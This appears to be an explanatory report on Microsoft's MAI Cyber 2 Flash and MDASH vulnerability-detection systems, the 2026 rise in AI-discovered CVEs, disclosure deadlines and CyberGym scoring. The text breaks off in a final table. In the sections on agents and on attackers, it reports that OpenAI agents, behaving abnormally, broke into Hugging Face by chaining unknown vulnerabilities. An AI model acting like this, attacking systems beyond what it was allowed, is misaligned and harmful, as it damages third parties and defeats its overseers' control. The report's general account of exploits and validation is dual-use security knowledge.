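# MAI Cyber 2 Flash: Microsoft's vulnerability-detection model and its limited release

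## What MAI Cyber 2 Flash is, and the terms needed to follow its story

MAI Cyber 2 Flash is an AI model for computer security that finds vulnerabilities in software, recommends fixes and helps security staff investigate threats. Microsoft announced it on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, the company's yearly conference for developers, IT staff and business leaders. Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that trains the company's own models, lists it first in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Microsoft does not offer the model through a general API, an interface through which any programmer could send it requests. According to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a software directory's summary of the announcement, the model will run only inside Microsoft's own security products, for eligible customers. The first rollout is due in mid-December 2026.

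### From a flaw to a fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner does not allow. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities because an attacker can't use them this way.

The textbook example is an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of a list. A program might keep five names in memory and show whichever one the user asks for by number. The programmer assumed that everyone would ask for a number from one to five and didn't write a check, but a user asks for number nine. Some programming languages stop the program with an error. Others, including C, don't check by default, so the program goes to the spot where a ninth name would be and shows whatever is there, which could be another customer's password. The programmer can fix this with one line of code that rejects any number outside the list.

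The mistake would be easy to spot in a ten-line program, but in a real one, the list may come from one file, a second file may shorten it, and a third may pass in the number from the internet. Each file looks correct on its own. Finding such flaws has therefore long been slow work for skilled people, and a model that can process a lot of code at once is useful for it.

Discovery is when a person or a tool notices suspicious code. The suspicion may be wrong, perhaps because a check elsewhere makes a request for number nine impossible. Validation settles whether the flaw is real, usually by running a test copy of the program and showing that the harmful behavior occurs. Without validation, the software's maintainers have to read and test every false alarm themselves.

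Triage means ranking the real flaws by urgency. The ranking depends on whether anyone on the internet can reach the flaw or only someone with an account, what an attacker would gain, and how many machines run the software. For example, an out-of-bounds read in a program that only its author uses would rank low.

A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Writing one can take minutes, but checking that it breaks nothing else takes longer, and the patch protects nobody until users install it. Microsoft releases most of its patches in one monthly batch, on a day the industry calls Patch Tuesday. *Microsoft’s Gigantic AI-Fueled Bug Disclosure Signals New Era For Security* (Alspach, 2026) counts the flaws in such a batch in CVEs. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw a number made up of a year and a serial number. Software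 makers, customers and scanning tools can use this number to identify the same flaw. For example, Heartbleed, an out-of-bounds read in the encryption library OpenSSL, is CVE-2014-0160. The public entry often appears with the patch, so that users learn of the flaw and the fix at the same time.

Not every flaw passes through all these stages, so the counts at each stage differ. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab used MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, to examine the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The work led to 59 bug reports to the kernel's maintainers, 33 CVE numbers and 38 fixes that the maintainers had merged. It also included eight demonstrations that a person with an ordinary account on a machine could take full control of it.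 A headline figure for "vulnerabilities found by AI" in this project could be any of these four numbers, so it means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

### Models, agents and harnesses

The model is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, that takes in text, including program code, and produces more text. Models process text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Companies charge per token, usually more for output than for input. Scanning a large body of code uses many tokens, so small differences in price add up.

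A model's context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. TrustList reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash has a context window of one million tokens, four times that of its predecessor, MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, that is about 100,000 lines. This is plenty for the flaw spread over three files, but a small fraction of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Something therefore has to select which parts of a large program to give the model.

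Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps consist of tokens, which add to the price of a response and the time it takes. The reasoning budget is the limit on how many tokens a model can use for these steps. A larger budget generally helps with hard problems but not with easy ones. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* describes a programming model that keeps its output brief on simple requests and uses more of its budget on difficult ones. The same model can get quite different test results at different budgets, so a comparison between models is hard to interpret unless it gives each model's budget.

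An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It can open a file, search for a word or run a program, then use the result to choose its next step. Given only the file that contains the list, a model without tools can at best flag that a check seems to be missing. An agent can search the other files for the check, then request number nine from a test copy. An agent may also do something that nobody asked for. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents, behaving abnormally, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, mentions this incident and adds that preventing harmful actions by AI is now the top concern of Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI.

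A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. MDASH is a harness that, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model*, uses more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Many agents can run on the same model, with different instructions and tools.

A general model handles law, poetry and programming alike. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on narrower material, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Microsoft's first security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, is an example. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces it to the programming model MAI-Code-1-Flash, which derives from MAI-Thinking-1, a model for reasoning about complex problems. The training of MAI Cyber 2 Flash built on the earlier MAI Cyber models, according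 to Europa Press' *Microsoft presenta su nueva familia de modelos MAI* (2026).

Microsoft specialised the model mostly to reduce cost. "Flash" is a common industry label for a smaller, cheaper model meant for large volumes of work. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that Microsoft deliberately built its first security model small so that it could do most of the analysis of large bodies of code cheaply. The company kept the larger frontier models, the most capable general ones, for the most difficult tasks, which implies that it still expected them to do better on those tasks than its small specialist.

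### Scoring a model and scoring a system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. It can test a model with hardly any software around it or a whole system of agents, and this choice makes a large difference to the score. A model in a harness that shows it one file at a time will probably miss a flaw that spans three files. The same model may well find the flaw, and so score higher, if the harness gives it a search tool and a test machine.

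This ambiguity affected coverage of Microsoft's first security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. In July 2026 the company reported a result on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which an AI system must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* credits the result to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and MDASH together. Microsoft had designed the small model to take up to 90% of the tasks, while MDASH reserved the remaining, exceptionally hard ones for OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The result therefore belongs to a system that combines a harness with models from two companies. SecurityWeek, however, reported that Microsoft claimed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash beat the rival models. This understandable shorthand gives the small model sole credit for a result to which GPT 5.4 apparently contributed.

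The system's score is useful to customers who can get the model only inside MDASH, because they will be using the whole system. Determining whether Microsoft now trains better security models than OpenAI or Anthropic requires a different test, with every model run in the same harness and, as far as possible, on the same reasoning budget.

Even that test would not be perfectly neutral. Microsoft optimised MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for MDASH, and it trained MAI-Code-1-Flash directly with the harness of GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant in which that model works. A model tuned to one set of tools may do worse with another, so a common harness can understate how well it performs in its usual one. Any score given to a model alone therefore partly reflects how well the model suits the test's harness.

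### Why the same tool serves defenders and attackers

Security specialists call a technology dual use when it serves both protective and harmful ends. Vulnerability detection is a clear example. Looking for the missing check in the program with five names is the same work whether the person wants to add the check or read other people's passwords. The difference is in what they do after finding the flaw, and a model that examines code often has no reliable way to determine who sent it or why.

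Validation makes the overlap between defense and attack worse. The most convincing proof that a flaw is real is an exploit, a working way to use the flaw, which is also what an attacker needs. The eight demonstrations in the Linux research came from a defensive project meant to get the flaws fixed, but an attacker who obtained them before the fixes could have used them.

Defenders have more work than attackers, because they have to find, assess and patch every serious flaw and get the patches installed, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, describe attackers as "probing an ever-growing mountain of code for just a single weakness". Speed also matters, and Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) is about how AI accelerates attacks and how organisations can defend themselves "at machine speed".

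Defenders have advantages that Microsoft tends not to emphasize in its warnings. They usually have the full source code and can search it before the software reaches customers, and one patch blocks everyone who might have found the same flaw later. Whether cheap detection helps defenders more than attackers probably depends less on the model than on who gets it first and how fast patches reach the machines that need them.

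Microsoft's rules for the first model follow from this. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* lists any use other than defensive security work within MDASH as out of scope. Because this rule limits what customers may do with the model but doesn't remove its abilities, it also matters who gets access. Axios reported that in July Microsoft chose to vet customers for the first model instead of releasing it publicly. According to 凤凰网, the company again plans to start with a small group for the new model.

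### The main dates

Microsoft writes the name of its first security model with hyphens and the names of the later two without.

- May 2026: Microsoft presents MDASH.
- 27 July 2026: Microsoft releases MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for use inside MDASH.
- 27 October 2026: Microsoft releases an update, MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash.
- 17 November 2026: Microsoft announces MAI Cyber 2 Flash at Ignite.
- Mid-December 2026: the rollout is due to begin, with MAI Cyber 2 Flash automatically replacing the existing MAI model in MDASH for eligible customers.

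## April to November 2026: the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave the model to Microsoft and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

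The announcement included three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had escaped automated testing tools that ran the faulty line five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account. Anthropic reported that the model made nearly all of its discoveries without human guidance.

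By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the industry's scale, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The Mozilla comparison is probably the most informative because the same organisation searched similar code both times, though it may have searched harder the second time.

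Outsiders could check little of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained on 8 June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because they help attackers. Still, the figure of 10,000 comes only from Anthropic and its partners, so the public counts are better evidence.

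### How far the public counts rose

The broadest count is the number of new CVE records. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives monthly totals of the records from every organisation that can issue them. Epoch AI counts each record in the month it was published, which may be months after the vulnerability was discovered.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
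|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1.2 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1.4 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 2.1 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 2.6 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 3.5 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 4.0 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5.7 |
| **January to November** | **42,369** | **106,057** | **2.5** |

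The last monthly multiple is slightly inflated because November 2025 had unusually few records. The November 2026 count was 4.3 times the monthly average for 2025. Forecasters did not expect this increase. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) projected 65,632 records for the whole year from data up to the end of April. A June forecast by FIRST, an international association of security teams, was about 66,000, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The actual total passed both forecasts in September.

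Mythos cannot explain the whole rise, which began before the model was announced. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), the number of vulnerabilities reported across GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people reporting them more than doubled. Anthropic was already using Mythos in the weeks before 7 April, which may account for some of the March increase. Growth was steepest from July onwards, which fits the industry's custom of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days after reporting it. Flaws reported in April would then appear in the catalogue in summer.

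CVE totals also depend on reporting habits. The Linux project, for example, began issuing its own CVE numbers in 2024 and gave them to thousands of routine bug fixes. To reduce this noise, Epoch AI (2026) counted only high and critical flaws from 21 major software makers and open-source projects. The monthly count peaked at about 490 before Mythos, then reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, five times the old record. Trivial reports therefore do not explain the surge, though Epoch AI cautions that some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

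Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) puts the average a year earlier at around 100 patches a month. In July 2026 Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Carrier Management (2026). *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) gives about 900 for September, and *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) gives a record 1,413 for October and 1,094 for November. The security company Tenable counted more than 5,160 flaws for the year up to 10 November.

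Other companies had similar jumps. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 fixes, up from 309 a year earlier, and one update to Google's Chrome browser contained 433, up from 11.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

Few CVE records credit AI. In spring, jgamblin put the share at under 1%. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, searched for Anthropic's contribution and found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and only one that named Project Glasswing. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) later merged two lists of AI-assisted discoveries for a total of 1,061, which would be about 3% of the records that Epoch AI counted for the first half of the year.

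These figures are minimums, because a CVE record doesn't have to state how a flaw was found, and a company that finds one in its own product has little reason to include that information. Software makers give AI a much larger role. Microsoft credits it with helping to find and fix the flaws covered by its recent updates, and Chrome's director of engineering told Bloomberg that the scale and speed of discovery came from better models and more investment in using them. AI is very likely the main cause of the rise, but nobody has published a reliable percentage for its share.

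AI may also be changing which flaws people find. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), a summary of research by Google, reports that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. This may partly reflect how findings are selected. Anthropic, for example, prioritizes critical and high-severity findings when it decides what to check and report.

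### Why a backlog forms

Anthropic priced Mythos for its partners at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A million input tokens is enough to read about 100,000 lines of code once. A real search takes many passes and produces a lot of output, but it still costs far less than weeks of a specialist's time. Validation, triage, patching and installation still take people's time, and their cost has not fallen at the same rate. For example, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Mythos found.

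Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source projects it scans. Coopersmith (2026) copied the first totals to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
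| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number without a known patch tripled to 4,458. Not all of these still need a patch, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, some reports are wrong, and some concern real bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix.

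The queue before that stage is longer. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The six outside security firms that Anthropic pays to check them had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers by this route, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without the outside check. In May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

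Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks, and attributed the difference to open-source projects usually relying on volunteers for fixes. Microsoft's thousand fixes a month are another example. The customers of such companies then face a backlog of their own, because they have to test and install every fix. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, a security vendor's account of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, says that even in the best-run organisations, 60–70% of flaws already under attack remain unpatched after a week.

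False alarms add to the work, although Mythos produces fewer than one might expect. The outside firms judged 90.6% of the serious findings they had checked by May to be real, and 94.2% of all those checked by November. These rates somewhat overstate the model's success at finding new flaws, because the firms count a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it. VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and one in OpenSSL where another company, AISLE, had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Maintainers also receive large numbers of poor, unscreened AI-generated reports from other people.

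### Faster attacks and shorter deadlines

Security companies agree that attackers have become faster, but their figures differ widely. Recorded Future puts the average time to exploit a vulnerability at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports Rapid7's average of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers Rapid7's data. VulnCheck's median time from publication to the first known attack is 80 days, down from 120.

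The averages of one day and medians of 80 days must come from different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's figure is higher because it includes many flaws, in anything from website plug-ins to firewalls, that attackers first used months after publication. The direction of change is therefore more reliable than any of the individual figures, although one count doesn't fit it. Garrity found that attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, even though far more flaws were available to them.

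The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now tells federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. On Tuesday 10 November, for example, it gave them until Friday to fix two flaws in a Barracuda email security product.

Three days later Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, changed its deadlines for software makers. Since 2021 it had allowed 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for users to install the patch before it published the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announces that the team will now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a separate limit of seven days for flaws already under attack, and the team has granted five exceptions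 in 12 years.

Silvanovich argues that secrecy protects users less than it used to. Other people with similar models may find the same flaw during the waiting period. Once a patch is out, attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from it almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of safety. Project Zero also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

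Vendors objected that a sudden change would expose users to flaws without a fix. They also feared that developers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. The gradual schedule is a response to these objections, but it doesn't remove them. If a patch takes two weeks, a 30-day limit leaves users 16 days to install it. Microsoft would usually have one scheduled update to deliver a fix, and occasionally none, since Patch Tuesdays can be five weeks apart. Shepherd (2026) points out in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that the limit also applies to volunteers.

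### Do defenders or attackers gain?

One argument that the surge helps defenders is that they are finding many of the flaws themselves. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 vulnerabilities in the Chrome update, so it could close them to attackers before most people knew of them. Known attacks have also not kept pace with discovery. Between January and 10 November 2026, CISA added 217 vulnerabilities to its list of those that attackers have used. That is a rate of about 250 a year, compared with the 241 additions Cisco Talos counted in 2025. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws as in 2025, but attackers had exploited only 21 of them, compared with 23 in 2025.

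Garrity found no sign that attackers favor flaws discovered by AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 on his merged list, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. He concludes that access to better models currently helps defenders more than attackers, and that the danger has been overhyped. He based part of this conclusion on Anthropic's public ledger of findings, which had not grown beyond the 1,611 entries it launched with. The ledger now has 7,349 entries, so that part of his argument is out of date, but the exploitation figures do not depend on it.

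Lists of known attacks have a different weakness, which is that they contain only what somebody noticed, often months later. CISA's list is also narrow. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws on them, of which CISA had listed 12. A flat count on CISA's list is therefore weak evidence that attacks are not increasing. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports from Google's research that the number of exploitations has almost doubled. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both exploitation and discovery.

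Those who think attackers benefit point mainly to the time between a patch's release and its installation. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, told Bloomberg in July that the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". He was more guarded in November, when only one of that month's Microsoft flaws was under attack before its patch appeared, and warned that this did not mean less exploitation overall. He argued that AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret. If he is right, attackers can learn a lot from every large batch of fixes, and customers who install patches slowly could be worse off than before.

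There is little direct evidence yet of criminals doing this at scale. Rapid7 saw AI used in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, though investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used it. AI is clearly capable of it, however. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg reported that the incident took hours, while a human would probably have needed weeks.

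Both sides can be right about different organisations. A company that owns its code, has a model to search it and can update its users automatically has probably gained from the surge. A volunteer project with a queue of reports, or a hospital that needs a month to test each update, is at greater risk from it.

### How Microsoft saw the problem in spring 2026

After the Mythos announcement, and before it had its own security model, Microsoft set out its view in *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape*. It accepted that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, but argued that the same abilities could favour defenders. Microsoft had tested Mythos on its own benchmark for detecting attacks, found a substantial improvement over earlier models, and planned to use models like it when developing its own software. It also said it would keep using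 several suppliers, because "no single model defines our strategy".

Microsoft's cloud customers would get fixes automatically. Microsoft now called installing every security update a fundamental requirement for customers who run its products on their own machines.

*Rethinking security for the age of AI*, which Microsoft published in July when it released its first security model, put more weight on cost and warned that "the cost of offense is falling". The spring text focused more on what happens after a model reports a possible flaw. Microsoft had learned from its own tests that finding flaws was only the first step, and that large numbers of unranked results could overwhelm developers. To address this, it had developed a harness for internal use that would run several models, check and rank their findings, and help build fixes. It planned to offer customers a preview in June.

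## May 2026: MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities

On 12 May 2026, Microsoft announced its multi-model agentic scanning harness under the codename MDASH. A few customers got it before June, when Microsoft had planned to offer it. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the system's design and first results. MDASH used generally available models at the time because the MAI Cyber models that now run inside it did not exist yet.

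Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team built MDASH. Several of its members came from Team Atlanta, which had won the AI Cyber Challenge, a $29.5 million competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Team Atlanta's system found and patched flaws in open-source software on its own. Windows is a harder target in one respect, because its source code is secret. Language models learn mostly from public text, so a model has to work out how Windows code behaves without having seen it in training.

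### From source code to a proven flaw

Microsoft describes five stages, with patching as separate work afterward. The earlier program with five names and a missing check shows what each stage does.

MDASH first prepares the code. It indexes the program so that agents can look up related code, and it examines past changes. It also maps the attack surface, meaning all the places where outside data enters the program. In the example of the list of names, the map would show that the number comes from the internet.

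In the scanning stage, agents called auditors go through the code and report possible flaws. Each report contains a hypothesis about what is wrong and the evidence for it. For example, an auditor might report that the program reads the list without first checking the number.

Other agents, called debaters, then validate the report by arguing for and against it. They consider whether an attacker's data can reach the faulty code and whether the attacker could gain anything from it. If another file already rejects every number above five, the debaters should find that file and the report should fail.

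Next, MDASH removes duplicates. A single missing check can lead to several reports if different parts of the program use the same list. MDASH can group these reports by the patch that would fix them, so engineers receive one report instead of several.

The last stage tries to prove that the flaw is real. MDASH constructs an input that should trigger the flaw, then runs the program with that input. For C and C++, it can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and stops the program if it accesses memory it shouldn't. A request for number nine would stop the program, proving that the flaw is real. Some types of flaw can't be tested this way, so MDASH presumably has to pass along some findings supported only by the debaters' arguments.

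Microsoft calls MDASH a discovery and remediation system, but the process it described in May ends with the proof. In June, Microsoft (2026) explained how customers could get from a finding to a fix. Microsoft Defender, the company's security product, adds information about the running software, such as whether it is exposed to the internet. GitHub Copilot's tools can then generate a patch and check it. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) adds that findings appear in GitHub next to the code that developers are reviewing. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, findings can block a new release until someone fixes the flaw. The same post lists fixing flaws at scale among the next goals, so MDASH was less mature at fixing flaws than at finding them.

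### Why MDASH uses many agents and several models

MDASH has more than 100 agents, which Microsoft developed by studying past CVEs and their patches. Microsoft gave each stage its own instructions, tools and rules for when to stop. An auditor has to notice suspicious code, while an agent in the proof stage has to build and run something, and Microsoft doesn't expect one agent to do both well in a single pass.

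The agents use a set of models that users can change. One of the most capable models available does the difficult reasoning, and a second provides an independent assessment. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger models, handle much of the debate because it involves many repetitive checks that each take little compute.

MDASH uses disagreement between models to help rank its findings. If an auditor reports a flaw and a debater running on another model can't refute it, MDASH treats the finding as more credible. Using a different model makes sense because a model that has misread code may misread it again when checking its own work. However, the models are only partly independent, since most large models are trained on much of the same public text.

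Neither of Microsoft's posts reports a run without the debate, so it is hard to tell how much the debate contributes. But when Microsoft examined 52 benchmark tasks that MDASH had failed, it found that the debaters had wrongly rejected a real flaw in ten of them.

Specialists can also add plugins that contain knowledge the models lack. Microsoft wrote one for the Common Log File System, a Windows component that keeps records for other programs. The plugin contains the rules for the component's files, which MDASH needs to build a valid test file. Without it, many findings in this component would have remained unproven.

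### The 16 Windows vulnerabilities

Microsoft credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and authentication (checking who a user is). Microsoft rated four of them Critical, the highest grade on its scale, and 12 Important, the next grade down.

| Component | What it does | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpip.sys | Handles basic network traffic | 1 | 9 |
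| ikeext.dll | Sets up keys for encrypted connections, such as VPNs | 1 | 1 |
| netlogon.dll | Checks logins on company networks | 1 | 0 |
| dnsapi.dll | Looks up the network addresses of websites and other machines | 1 | 0 |
| http.sys | Handles web requests | 0 | 1 |
| telnet.exe | Connects to other machines through an old text-based protocol | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **12** |

All four Critical flaws and one of the Important ones could allow remote code execution. Six others could crash or disable a service. The remaining five could reveal information, let an attacker bypass a security feature or give a user more rights than intended. An attacker could reach most of the 16 over a network without a password.

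Security companies outside Microsoft also treated these flaws as serious. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft patches 137 flaws, including critical Netlogon*, reports that Rapid7 ranked the Netlogon and DNS flaws among the month's three most serious. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) gives the DNS flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 but notes that attackers would have to meet a significant precondition to exploit it.

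Microsoft presented all 16 flaws as part of its May update, but its detailed descriptions show that it had patched two of the Critical ones in April. MDASH therefore accounted for at most 14 of the 137 flaws in the May update, or about 10%. In June Microsoft listed ten more, with severity scores from 5.5 to 9.8, in components that included the Windows kernel and Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines. The public lists show that MDASH could find important flaws in code that experts had reviewed for years, but the numbers were small compared with the monthly totals that Microsoft reached later in the year.

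### Tests on code with known flaws

Microsoft ran MDASH on code whose flaws the company already knew to measure how many the system missed, since a list of discoveries can't show that.

Microsoft first tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver that it gives to candidates in job interviews for security researchers. Microsoft had planted 21 flaws in the driver, and MDASH found all of them in one run with no false alarms. Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen the answers. However, the planted flaws are probably easier to find than accidental ones in a large product, because candidates have to be able to find them in a reasonable time.

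In the other test, Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of two real Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that the company's security response team had confirmed over five years and that later versions had fixed. MDASH found 96% of the 28 flaws in clfs.sys, the Common Log File System driver, and all seven in tcpip.sys.

This code is much more realistic, but the samples are small. A system that finds only two-thirds of such flaws would still find seven out of seven about 6% of the time. Microsoft had also written the special plugin for clfs.sys and built its agents from past vulnerabilities, which may have included some of those in the test. Public descriptions of the old flaws could have been in the models' training data, even though the code was not. Microsoft warned that the result doesn't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find, and it didn't report how many false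 alarms the system raised on these two components.

### How CyberGym works

Microsoft relied mainly on a public benchmark, CyberGym, to compare its system with rivals. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects and turned each one into a task. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, took the vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that caused each crash and later checks whether the developers have fixed the flaw. The Berkeley team could therefore obtain the code from before and after each patch, along with an input known to trigger the flaw.

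In the default setting, level 1, an AI system must produce an input that triggers the flaw. It receives the source code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, usually covering its type, cause and approximate location. It also gets a running copy of the unpatched program, so it can submit an input, see what happens and try again.

An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the patched one. Both versions contain sanitizers, tools like AddressSanitizer that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes. If the patched version crashes too, the input has probably triggered a different flaw, or the patch was incomplete. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

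For the program with five names, the description might state that the program fails to check a number before using it to read from its list. The AI system would have to find that code and work out how a number from outside the program reaches it. A request for number nine would then crash the old version, while the patched version would reject it.

The benchmark has three other levels. Level 0, the hardest, withholds the description, so the system has to search for flaws without help. Level 2 adds a crash record showing the functions and lines involved. Level 3 also provides the patch, to simulate the position of an attacker who studies a newly released fix.

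Level 1 was difficult when the benchmark appeared. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In their own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, scoring 22.0% with reasoning turned on and 7.7% without it. Models specialised in programming solved at most 2%, so ordinary coding skill was not enough.

A level 1 score measures how well a system can reproduce known flaws when told roughly what to look for. It doesn't measure how many unknown flaws the system would find, how many false alarms it would raise or whether it could write a patch. The tasks cover only memory errors, mostly in C and C++, and leave out many other kinds of flaw, such as a website that lets one customer open another's account. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a later release from the same research group, tests finding, proving and patching flaws from start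 to finish.

All the flaws were public by April 2025, so another concern is that newer models may have seen the patches in training. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of this, but they tested 2025 models, not the ones MDASH used a year later.

### The scores in May 2026

MDASH solved 1,333 of the 1,507 tasks at level 1, a score of 88.45%. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, this put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives figures for two other recent models, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6 when it introduced Mythos.

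| System | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| MDASH, with several models | 88.45% |
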